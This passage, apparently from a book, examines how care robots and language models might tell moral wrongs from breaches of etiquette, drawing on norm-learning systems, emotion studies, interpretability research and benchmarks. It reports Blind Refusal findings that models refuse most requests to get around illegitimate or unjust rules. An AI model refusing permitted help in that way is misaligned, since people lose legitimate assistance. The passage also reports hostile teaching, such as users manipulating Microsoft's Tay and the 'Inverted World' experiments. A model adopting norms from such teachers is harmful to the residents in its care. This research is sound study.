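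To apply the right norms, the robot must recognize its context. It could gather clues, such as the room, the time of day and the roles of the people present, until one context is clearly the most likely, and then activate all the norms for that context. Alternatively, individual features could activate individual norms, so that seeing someone else's phone would activate the rules about other people's phones. Either way, the robot must make fairly fine distinctions. Malle and colleagues give the example of a nursing robot that has learned to be quiet in a patient's room and must then learn to answer when the patient asks it a question.

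### What people do and what they say

People seldom state the rules that everyone around them already knows. A language model can learn many of these rules from text, but a robot in the lounge would still have to learn a lot by watching. Malle, Bello and Scheutz illustrate the difficulty with a beach on a hot day, where many people are eating ice cream and many are standing in line for it. Only standing in line follows a norm. An observer might guess this because the line is orderly, while people eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways. Another clue is that people wait even though they would all prefer to be served at once, and their waiting benefits the people ahead of them.

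These clues help separate norms from preferences, but they don't separate morality from etiquette. Good table manners also take some effort and make the meal nicer for others, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz list them among the behaviors whose benefits to others suggest a norm.

Prohibitions are even harder to learn by watching, because there is usually nothing to see when people comply. A robot that sees a resident reading the newspaper can't tell from this that he is forbidden to steal. It would learn more if he stole something and a nurse shouted at him, but by then the harm would be done. Her shouting would also mainly show how strongly she objected, not what kind of rule he had broken.

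Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore recommend that designers give a robot a starting set of norms and let it learn the rest. Malle and colleagues propose collecting the starting set by surveying the community and consulting sources such as training manuals. The robot would then play a text or virtual-reality game in which it proposes actions and people from the community correct it. This way, it could learn that entering a room unannounced is rude before it startles a real patient. They had not yet fully tested this design when they published it.

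### From a sentence to a learned norm

The computer scientist Taylor Olson has built a working system that learns norms from statements. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, describes its latest form, which runs on a reasoning program called Companion. Suppose a nurse tells a robot with this system, "You should not call residents by their first names." The system would process her sentence roughly as follows:

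1. It parses the sentence, matching the words to concepts in a knowledge base of nearly a million facts. If a word is ambiguous, it keeps the possible meanings until it can choose between them.
2. It creates a *norm frame*, a record with slots for the behavior, the context and the evaluation. The behavior is calling a resident by her first name, and the evaluation is "impermissible". The context is empty, so the norm always applies. If the nurse later explains that she meant only in front of visitors, the system can fill in the context without changing the rest.
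3. It treats her statement as evidence about whether people in the home consider the behavior obligatory, optional or impermissible. In Olson's experiments, a statement puts a weight of 0.9 on whatever it supports. The other 0.1 stays uncommitted, in case the speaker is unreliable.
4. It combines her statement with what other people have said, using a mathematical theory of evidence called Dempster-Shafer theory. For each evaluation this gives a lower limit, the weight that directly supports it, and an upper limit, the weight that doesn't contradict it. If the average of the two limits is at least 0.9, the system concludes that the community holds the norm.

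After the nurse's statement, the limits for "impermissible" are 0.9 and 1, which average 0.95, so the robot believes her. If the cook then says that first names are fine, the standard rule for combining evidence lowers the average to 0.5, and the robot no longer believes that the home has such a norm. If a second nurse agrees with the first, the average rises to about 0.91, and the robot again believes that the norm exists. Olson's latest version uses a modified rule, which may give somewhat different numbers.

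A robot can reasonably learn a custom about names by letting two people outvote one. But with the same procedure, it would just as easily adopt a norm of taking cash from purses if two visitors told it to and only one resident objected.

### Why learning alone blurs the distinction

Other ways of learning have similar problems. A reinforcement learner receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns to maximize the total. Suppose the residents can press a button to show displeasure, and the robot loses a point with each press. It loses one point for putting sugar in Mr. Alvarez's tea, one for calling a resident by her first name and one for taking a banknote out of a purse. The first action went against one man's preference, the second broke a custom and the third took somebody's property, but the penalty is the same each time, and the robot has nothing else to learn from.

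Malle and colleagues object that in reinforcement learning, a reward function doesn't separate other people's personal preferences from a community's norms unless somebody builds in further distinctions. Counting objections would help the robot recognize the sugar in the tea as a matter of personal preference, since only Mr. Alvarez minds it. It wouldn't help the robot distinguish using a first name from stealing a banknote, because nearly everyone objects to both. A larger penalty for theft would make the robot avoid theft more reliably, but the robot wouldn't learn from it that the director can permit first names and can't permit stealing.

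How often people comply with a rule is no better as a guide. In a month when every visitor uses surnames and none steals, both rules have perfect compliance. People also often break some moral rules. Olson and Forbus note in *Learning Norms via NL Teachings* that people often cheat, although they should not.

The robot could ask its teachers Turiel's questions. For example, it could ask the nurse whether using first names would be fine if the director permitted it, ask the same about theft, and store each answer with the norm it concerns. This might work well with honest and sensible teachers, but Olson worries about what would happen with teachers who lack either quality.

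Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from the people it talked to on Twitter. Within hours some of them got it to post hateful remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. Olson argues that even if Tay had met only decent people, its moral beliefs would have been right by luck. The dissertation illustrates this with Gullible Joe, a character who believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese. If it turned out that they were right, Joe's belief would be true, but it wouldn't be knowledge, because he would have believed them whether or not they were right. Similarly, a robot that considers theft wrong only because its teachers said so would have approved of theft if they had called it acceptable as a joke, out of malice or by mistake.

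Conventions are different, because they depend on what people accept. If everyone in the home sincerely told the robot that residents go by first names, that would probably be the custom, and the robot would be right to believe them.

Olson's argument assumes that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. A designer who doubts this could still want a robot that a few malicious visitors can't persuade to steal.

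### Moral axioms and hostile teachers

Olson's remedy is to give the robot a few moral axioms that teaching cannot override. The dissertation uses seven. Six prohibit restricting others' freedom, acting unfairly, keeping people from resources they need, harming anyone, lying and breaking agreements. The seventh is a duty to help.

Before the system adopts what people have told it, it tries to derive its own verdict from the axioms and its knowledge of the world. If somebody says that it is good to kick dogs, for example, the system can reason that a dog is an agent, that kicking an agent harms it, and that harming agents is impermissible. It then rejects the claim, however many people repeat it. If the system can't derive a verdict, it adopts the community's view.

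This restores the distinction that learning blurred. In effect, the system holds the norms it can trace to an axiom regardless of what people say, and holds the rest only because of what people say. If it finds no connection between first names and any axiom, it will treat the custom about surnames as a convention and drop it when the home does.

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested an earlier version with five axioms. They collected 133 descriptions of violations from studies that had used the moral/conventional task. After removing duplicates, they had 34 moral cases and 75 conventional ones. They invented an "Inverted World" in which people teach the opposite of every norm, such as that one ought to hit people, talk back to teachers and eat with one's fingers. A good learner should accept eating with one's fingers but reject hitting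 people.

| Cases in the Inverted World | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral duties to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

Without axioms, the system accepted everything it was told. With them, it rejected every attempt to teach it that a forbidden act was right, and still learned all the odd conventions except the one about talking back to a teacher, which it rejected because it linked talking back to harm. The dissertation repeats the test with seven axioms and reports the same scores.

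The system failed on duties for a logical reason. A ban on harming people forbids every way of harming them, such as kicking, but a duty to help people doesn't require every way of helping them, since nobody can do them all. The system therefore couldn't reject the advice "you should not help someone that is injured", and treated it as a local custom. That would be a serious flaw in a care home, where neglect is at least as likely as assault.

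The perfect score on prohibitions is also less impressive than it looks. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to agree with their axioms. For the later test, Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to the knowledge base by hand. One of these rules says that banishing someone because of a disability is discrimination, and it seems to have been written for a particular test case. The researchers also queried the system in a formal language, so it didn't have to interpret a messy scene. The experiment shows that axioms can protect a moral judgment from bad teaching once the system has the facts that connect the axioms to the judgment, but it doesn't show how often a robot would have those facts in an ordinary week.

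### Who chooses the axioms

Olson considers the objection that axioms come from people too. The robot would still believe what somebody told it, except that the programmers would now have a higher status than everyone else. If ordinary teachers could easily have been wrong, so could the programmers, and then the robot's moral beliefs would again be right by luck. Olson replies that the axioms should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on one society's outlook, and that the programmers should choose them as if they didn't know their own place in that society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Olson admits that this reply may not fully answer the objection.

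Few societies approve of harm in general, so programmers from different places might well agree on an axiom against it. They would agree much less about what counts as harm. Olson and Forbus say their approach should reject the belief, which Shweder recorded in India, that eating chicken after a father's funeral is morally wrong because it harms his soul. They would allow the rule against eating it to be a convention.

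A short list of axioms can also omit some moral wrongs. The visitor who secretly read a resident's diary hadn't lied, broken an agreement or taken anything she needed, and it isn't obvious that he had harmed her, restricted her freedom or treated her unfairly. If the system couldn't connect his act to any of the seven axioms, it would treat her privacy as a custom and stop respecting it as soon as enough people told it to. Axioms can also be too strict. Olson notes that a robot following a flat prohibition on harm would rebuke a surgeon for cutting into a patient, and suggests that the axioms might work better as reasons against an act than as final verdicts.

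A designer could use remembered cases instead of axioms. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a kitchen robot that is about to bring someone a knife from behind. It compares its plan with three stored scenes. The most similar is an attack from behind with a baseball bat, which scores 0.4465, slightly more than a surprise with a bunch of flowers, at 0.4285, so the robot changes its plan. After it adds a spoken warning, the closest match is a cook who warns people that he is passing with a hot saucepan, and the robot goes ahead. This method avoids general principles, but somebody still had to decide which scenes to store and which of them were wrong. Without the baseball bat scene, the flowers would have been the closest match to the original plan, and the robot would have approached with the knife and said nothing.

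### Anger and disgust as evidence

The care robot has no emotions to guide it, but the people around it do. When a nurse looks furious, she has probably noticed something that matters, and the robot may be able to infer from her emotion what kind of thing it is.

Heerdink, Koning and colleagues (2019), in *Emotions as guardians of group norms*, tested whether people infer the type of violation from others' emotional reactions. They expected anger to suggest a violation of autonomy (harm or unfairness to others) and disgust to suggest a violation of purity (such as contamination of the body). They chose behavior that observers could interpret either way.

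In the first study, 174 Dutch participants read about a group of friends who share a platter of fried snacks. Elsa starts eating greedily while Hanna watches, either angrily or with disgust. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well descriptions of the group's norms applied. When Hanna was angry and said nothing, the average rating was 5.42 for autonomy norms and 3.15 for purity norms. When she was disgusted, the averages were 5.18 and 4.28. Compared with her anger, her disgust made the greed seem a good deal more impure and only slightly less selfish.

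The second study was the only one of the three to show actual faces. In a video, a student outside a classroom pours liquor into her bottle of cola and drinks it. A teacher or fellow student looks on with a neutral, angry or disgusted face. The 154 participants again gave relatively more weight to autonomy after an angry face than after a disgusted one.

In the third study, 399 people recruited online read about two employees, Ben and Tom, discussing something Ben did that morning, but weren't told what it was. Some participants read that Tom was expressing strong anger about it, others that he was expressing strong disgust, and the rest read nothing about his feelings. Both emotions made participants much more confident that Ben had done something inappropriate, and to about the same degree. But which emotion Tom expressed made little difference to the type of violation they inferred. Tom's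 reaction, mainly whether he showed any emotion, explained 27 percent of the variation in participants' ratings of the two kinds of violation, while the link between the specific emotion and the kind of violation explained 0.4 percent.

Across Heerdink and colleagues' six studies, including three in a supplement, the difference between anger and disgust was 0.43 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.64), a small to medium effect. They suggest that it might be larger in real life, where tone of voice and posture accompany facial expressions. On this evidence, a robot should rely on an emotional reaction more to detect that something is wrong than to identify the problem.

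The studies also compared the wrong pair of categories for most of the robot's work. They are relevant to distinguishing the stolen cash from the water glass, but not from the first name. The theory behind them links a third emotion, contempt, to violations of a community's standards, which might have been closer to etiquette. Heerdink and colleagues left contempt out, partly because people find it harder to recognize in a face.

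### Updating on an angry reaction

Bayes' theorem gives the robot a way to use such evidence without relying on it too much. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that 20 percent of the violations in the home are moral. Suppose also that a bystander reacts angrily to 60 percent of moral violations and to 20 percent of the others. The robot sees a violation that it can't classify, and then sees that a bystander is angry. The probability that the violation is moral is now:

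(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

Out of 100 violations, 20 would be moral, and 12 of those would make the bystander angry. Of the other 80, 16 would also make the bystander angry. So 12 of the 28 angry reactions, or 43 percent, would be to moral violations. The anger more than doubles the robot's estimate of the chance that the violation is moral, but a breach of manners or taste is still more likely because those are so much more common. Whether 43 percent is enough to act on depends on what the robot would do and how bad a mistake would be.

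The calculation assumes that the robot can tell when someone is angry. In the video study, the actress had practiced her expressions from standard photographs of anger and disgust. Even so, when she played an angry fellow student, participants rated her face 6.13 out of 7 for disgust and only 5.57 for anger. If the robot's software detected 80 percent of angry reactions and also reported anger in 10 percent of cases without any, a report of anger would raise the estimate from 20 percent to only about 35 percent.

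Prejudice is harder to correct for, because the robot may read the anger correctly. Suppose three residents glare at a gay couple, as the indignant person in Hutton's example might. If the robot treats each glare as separate evidence, its estimate rises to 87 percent. But the residents may have grown up with the same prejudice, in which case the second and third glares add little evidence. Either way, more confidence wouldn't make the robot right. The residents' anger is evidence that *they* see a moral violation, which Olson would have the robot record as a fact about what this group believes.

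Often the robot has no reaction to observe. With the same illustrative numbers, a bystander who sees the violation and doesn't get angry should lower the robot's estimate from 20 percent to 11 percent. If nobody saw it, the estimate should stay at 20 percent, and a robot that treated the lack of a witness like a calm bystander would wrongly lower it. A bystander can also mislead the robot if she is angry but too polite or frightened to show it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz add that people express disapproval less often in societies where most people follow the rules, and a well-run care home may be similar. Thieves also tend to wait until nobody is looking, so the robot may be the only witness when someone takes the cash from the purse, and it will have to classify the act without seeing anyone else's reaction.

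## How language models separate moral from other judgments

A robot that is the only witness to a violation could still consult a language model. These models learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, including many complaints about theft, bad manners and ugly decor. A model may have learned from such complaints how people would react to what the robot saw.

General-purpose language models can now control robots as well as advise them. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, models such as Gemini and Grok act as the robot. In a care robot built this way, the same model might choose the robot's actions and judge whether a visitor had stolen something or merely been rude. Confusing theft with rudeness could then directly affect what the robot does.

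### Ketchup on a Caesar salad

Early systems often mistook breaches of convention for moral wrongs. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. A user typed in an act, and Delphi returned a short comment and a label meaning good, bad or discretionary. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested it on 16 vignettes that psychologists had written as breaches of social convention. In one, a man covers his chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. People had found such acts odd but not immoral, rating their wrongness 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong, including the ketchup, and never used the discretionary label. It also called the acts wrong in all five of Haidt's shocking but harmless stories, including the one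 about the family that eats its dog.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) repeated the exercise three years later with 21 better models from six companies. Each model rated how wrong the acts were in 116 vignettes from the same family, again from 0 to 4. Most models rated the breaches of social norms close to zero on average. The exceptions were xAI's Grok models and Meta's models, which rated them at least as severely as Americans had in the original survey.

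This is a clear improvement on Delphi, but the test is easier than it looks. One of the supposed breaches is using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one, which hardly anyone has a rule against. A model that correctly rates this harmless personal choice zero might still confuse stealing cash with calling a resident Margaret, which does break a rule. The ratings also measure how serious an act is and only indirectly what kind of wrong it is, which was Shoemaker's objection to Blair's research on psychopathic offenders. Psychologists published the vignettes in 2015, so the models' training data may include them.

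Turiel's full task also requires reasons, and models have done well at giving them for some time. For *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues took ten moral and conventional transgressions from Aharoni's earlier research on offenders and asked university students and GPT-4 to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong. Nearly 300 Americans then compared GPT-4's explanations with the best student answers, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They preferred GPT-4's on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. But a persuasive explanation doesn't show how the model reached its verdict, or whether the reasons it gave played any part in it.

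### Looking inside the models

A model might rate the ketchup zero because it distinguishes taste from morality, or just because the sentence contains no alarming words. To find out which, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* with 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They asked whether the parts of a model that produce moral judgments also produce judgments about manners, taste and prudence.

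They used minimal pairs, each made of two phrases that differ by only a word or so. If the model responds differently to the two phrases, the difference must come from that word. The table gives one pair for each standard.

| Standard | What both phrases describe | Word in the better version | Word in the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | How someone treats a crying child | Comforting | Mocking |
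| Prudential | Preparing a tent for a first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | What a guest does about the host on arrival | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | Cutting a historic mansion's hedges | Trimming | Hacking |
| Evidence | Handling a surprising statistic before using it | Verifying | Trusting |

Five annotators, who didn't know which standard each pair was meant to illustrate, rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on which version was better and on whether the difference was moral, normative but not moral, or neither. That left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 from the other four standards, and 40 descriptive pairs in which nobody's conduct is judged, such as a harvest after good or bad weather. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' average rating for moral relevance was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs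 from the other four standards.

The researchers then added "is morally" or just "is" to each phrase. They scored the phrase by taking the total probability the model gave to 14 approving continuations, such as "right" and "good", and subtracting the total for 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". If "comforting" scores higher than "mocking", the model rates the better version more favorably, and the gap between the scores measures how much more.

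Next they looked for the components responsible for the gap. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. One of the smallest models in the study has 512 of them. When the model reaches the end of "mocking a crying child at the playground is", some heads carry forward the information that the phrase began with "mocking".

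Liga and colleagues used activation patching to find out which heads matter. They ran the model on the phrase with "mocking", but replaced a single head's output with its output for "comforting". If the model's answer moved toward approval, that head contributed to the judgment. They repeated this for every head and expressed each head's effect as a share of the total. For example, if swapping one head's output changed the score by 0.03, and the changes for all the heads added up to 0.6, that head's share would be 5 percent.

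The researchers had already chosen ten attention heads in each model that stood out on an earlier set of 73 moral pairs. If the models had components specialized for morality, these heads should have been among them and had a larger effect on the new moral pairs than on the pairs about hosts and hedges.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

The ten supposedly moral heads did not contribute more to moral judgments than to other normative judgments. When the prompt ended in "is morally", their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other normative pairs, averaged across the 14 models (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When it ended in "is", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads contributed slightly less to moral judgments. Their share was not much higher on moral pairs in any single model.

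The heads affect the models' judgments. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling them typically shrank the gap between the better and worse versions by 23 percent for moral pairs and 28 percent for the other normative pairs. Without the word, the gap typically shrank by 18 and 21 percent. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, an older collection of acceptable and unacceptable acts, disabling the ten heads removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between the two groups, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3 percent.

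The ten heads may not be specific to norms. Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones. They seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad that the model uses for cruel remarks, botched hedges and lost raffles.

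The study also shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for a moral component. Many researchers break a model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognizable topics. Liga and colleagues found features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but these features mostly detected the word "morally". When "is morally" was added to the end of phrases about things like the harvest, those phrases activated the features 70 to 99 percent as strongly as moral phrases did.

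### Naming a standard and judging by it

The same models could tell the standards apart when prompted. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then phrases ending in "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "manners" and "taste". Every model, including the smallest, gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

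The models responded to who was at risk, not only to the topic. The researchers wrote 23 sets of twins, which describe nearly the same act but differ in who bears the consequences. For instance, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. In 84 percent of the twins, the models gave more probability to moral words when other people were at risk. A care robot would need to make the same distinction between a resident who leaves her own walking frame behind and a visitor who takes it.

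However, identifying which standard applied made little difference to the models' evaluations. In the eight models with up to three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Liga and colleagues located the pattern of activity associated with moral words and removed it. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11 percent, and the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all. They also added activity typical of moral phrases, which made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral when asked but lowered their evaluations of everything, not just of moral acts.

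So a small model might correctly label the missing cash as a moral matter and the use of a first name as a matter of manners, then judge both by much the same process. That isn't necessarily a defect, since some psychologists think people also judge theft and rudeness with one general capacity, and a shared process can still produce sensible verdicts. But we classify a violation to decide what follows from it, such as whether the director's permission would make it acceptable. Liga and colleagues didn't test whether the label influences that kind of reasoning, and the small effect on verdicts suggests an engineer shouldn't count on it. It would be safer to ask the model explicitly which standard applies, then use the answer to choose the next question.

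These findings come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger, and outsiders can't examine their inner workings. The pattern hardly changed between the smallest and largest models in the study, which is some reason to expect it in bigger ones, but a much larger model could have developed separate machinery. Another limitation is that the models completed short English phrases instead of holding a conversation. When they had to choose between two options labeled A and B, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

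### Where the categories come from

Other researchers have studied how models organize morality itself. Most start from Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes liberty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each of the first five foundations with a control category of social norm breaches, based on Turiel's distinction.

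For each foundation they computed a direction, roughly the average difference between the model's internal activity for violations of that foundation and its activity for other violations. They then tested whether these directions could pick out moral content in Reddit posts that people had labeled. Seven of the models had been trained only to predict text. In all seven, each of the five directions separated moral posts from the social-norm baseline, though some did so only slightly better than chance. Further training in how to behave strengthened some of these separations and weakened others. Models therefore seem to pick up a rough distinction between morality and convention from ordinary text, before a company trains them to be polite or harmless.

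But the foundations don't match Turiel's categories. A girl who takes the car against her father's orders violates the foundation of authority, but Turiel would ask whether the act would be fine if her father allowed it. A model that organized its judgments by foundation might treat a visitor's use of an elder's first name as disrespect, and therefore as a moral matter.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined three models with up to about seven billion parameters and found separate but related directions for six moral foundations. The average similarity between these directions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. The moral categories evidently have something in common, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this might be emotional charge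 rather than morality, since cruelty, betrayal and desecration are all upsetting to read about.

Models also process a moral question differently depending on how it is framed. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found that models from three developers have separate internal directions for questions framed in terms of rules and questions framed in terms of consequences. Shi describes this as sensitivity to styles of moral reasoning but does not claim that the models have internalized the reasoning. A care robot's model may therefore process the same incident differently when asked "Did he break a rule?" than when asked "Did he hurt anyone?", so a designer should ask both.

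### When moral badness leaks into other judgments

If a model uses much of the same machinery to judge every kind of good and bad, one kind of judgment might distort another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. People who rated the 68 sentences judged morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two ratings.

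For most of the open-weight models in the study, the moral content of a sentence affected its grammar rating. In one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between grammar and moral ratings was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to +10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. The closed commercial models didn't make this mistake.

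The morality of a scene can distort a language model's estimate of what an object is worth. Cho and colleagues added an object to each scene, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked the models to rate its economic value. The models gave higher ratings to objects near a good deed than to objects near a bad one. The correlation between the economic ratings and the morality of the scene was 0.46 in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, 0.28 in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.73 in Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen's ratings followed the morality of the scene much more closely than they followed actual prices.

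Moral value distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but bad grammar and low prices hardly affected their moral ratings, which matched people's very closely. When the researchers suppressed the moral direction inside three open-weight models, the models' ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, which suggests that moral information had been interfering. This fix would be undesirable in a care robot because it would suppress the robot's sensitivity to morality.

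The result for prices is harder to interpret than the one for grammar, because Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices and not with people's estimates. People, like the models, might value a watch less after seeing a criminal wear it. The study didn't test judgments of beauty or manners, but a designer should still check whether a robot rates a poster as uglier when the visitor who hung it is also suspected of theft. Accusing people of theft because they have bad taste would be a more alarming error, but the one-way pattern gives some reason to think it is less likely.

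### Rules that an authority can change

A full test of authority independence would check whether a model accepts the use of first names once the director allows it but still objects to theft whatever she says. Recent studies come close to testing each of these responses, but none tests both in the same model.

*LUDIUS* comes close to the first. The robot's instructions include the rules of the house, and *LUDIUS* reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes to see whether models were following the instructions or just doing what is customary in most homes. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed one. The models evidently treat household customs as something a household can change, as a robot must when one home uses surnames and the next uses first names.

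But a model that obeyed whatever it was told would get the same score. To rule that out, the researchers would have to add a rule such as "visitors may take cash from residents' purses" and see whether the model still objected.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether language models help people get around rules that don't deserve to be followed. Some of the rules came from an illegitimate authority, some were unjust or absurd, and others had a justified exception. For example, a care home might forbid residents to phone their families, and a resident might ask for help evading the rule. Models refused 75.4 percent of requests involving such rules, even though the requests raised no separate safety concerns. In 57.5 percent of all cases, they engaged with the reason the rule might not bind anyone, but this often didn't change what they did.

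Refusing to help isn't the same as judging an act wrong, and companies train their models to be cautious. But these refusals resemble the answers of Blair's psychopathic offenders in giving rules too much weight. They also show that a model can recognize that an authority has overstepped and still side with it. A care robot with this habit would refuse to help visitors steal, but it could also enforce a bad director's rules.

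### Noticing a violation in a messy scene

In most of these tests, somebody has already described the act in a sentence, and words like "stole" or "mocking" reveal what is morally relevant. A robot has to notice those details for itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They counted only one that made the model pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only five that used anything other than text.

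This could make models look more capable than they are. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked people to compare answers from six models with answers from the public. On 12 vignettes from published research, the models did at least as well as the public at every skill tested. The researchers then wrote 12 new stories with less moral language and plenty of irrelevant detail. On these, three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did worse than the public at identifying what mattered morally. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers had also selected the best of the public's answers, which made the comparison harder for the models.

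*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models that accept both text and images. GPT-4o reasoned correctly about five norms 98.75 percent of the time from text and 92.5 percent of the time from images, so pictures alone aren't the main obstacle. The models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. A robot will need metanorms to decide whether to rebuke someone.

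Scores fall much further when a model has to choose what to do. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about video clips filmed from a participant's viewpoint, similar to what a robot's camera would record. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, and the person filming has to balance helping against staying safe. The model picks the best of five actions and the best reason for it. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70 percent of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to misperceiving the scene.

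Some errors have a simpler cause, which is that models confuse what they see people do with what they should do themselves. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an extra option to multiple-choice questions of this sort. Models chose it about 10 percent of the time when it was a random action from another video, but when it was something that someone in the same video was doing, they chose it 35 percent of the time in one comparison and 52 percent in another. A robot that makes this mistake might see a visitor going through a purse and conclude that it should do the same.

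More recent tests have the model act instead of answering questions. *NormAct* (2026) sets tasks without mentioning the relevant norm, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with the norm 21.6 percent of the time. Compliance rose to 50.2 percent when a separate system examined the scene and supplied a hint about the norm, and hints written by people raised it further.

*NormGym* (November 2026) suggests the same conclusion. It measures how often a model completes its task and how often it does so while respecting local norms. The benchmark reports two sets of results, and the table shows the set with higher scores on the second measure.

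| | Completed the task | Completed it and followed the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| People | 100% | 88% |
| A language model that knew the norms | 99.7% | 90.7% |

The last row suggests that the models can follow norms once they know them but mostly fail at working out what they are. *LoSoNA* (2026), which tests whether models pick up the customs of a group chat, found something similar for only some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 36.8 to 84.2 percent when its instructions drew attention to norms, and Claude Fable 5 reached 81.6 percent with the same instructions. GPT-5.5 improved only from 34.2 to 36.8 percent.

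Almost all the norms in these tests concern manners, coordination or safety, and a benchmark that counts every breach equally can't show whether a model would rate theft as more serious than queue-jumping. Based on these scores, staff at the care home should tell the robot the local customs instead of expecting it to infer them, and engineers should test separately whether it detects serious wrongs that nobody has pointed out.

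### Whether correct sorting counts against the need for feeling

Semler left open the empirical question of whether a system without feelings can use moral concepts correctly. The evidence so far suggests that it can when somebody has already described the act in words. Even a one-billion-parameter model's output usually matches the standard that people would name, and there is no good evidence that such a model feels guilt or anger. This counts against the claim that an agent must feel emotions to tell moral violations from breaches of etiquette or taste.

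The models learned the distinction from people's writing, so a sentimentalist such as Nichols can still argue that those people needed feeling to draw it in the first place. That wouldn't be an obstacle for the care robot, which will always have people to learn from, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped that a machine could discover morality independently.

Rodogno could also reply that the models have learned to predict what people call moral but haven't mastered when guilt and anger are *warranted*. The benchmarks can't rule this out, because they mostly score models by their agreement with people. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer of some kind. To test for mastery, researchers would need cases in which most people react wrongly, as Hutton's indignant observer does to the gay couple, and would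 have to check whether the model can explain why the reaction is mistaken. Even this test wouldn't measure motivation, since a model can label an act correctly and still act as if it hadn't, as the models in *Blind Refusal* did.

Something inside language models may also serve some of the functions of emotion without being felt. The models have internal representations of emotions, and the component that Reblitz-Richardson found in all six moral categories may be emotional charge. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing a model's representations of anger and guilt and then asking it to sort thefts from breaches of etiquette. If it sorted them as well as before, the case that the distinction doesn't require emotion would be considerably stronger. If it did worse, that would be evidence that the distinction depends on something like emotion, though not on feeling it.

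## Giving a robot simulated emotions

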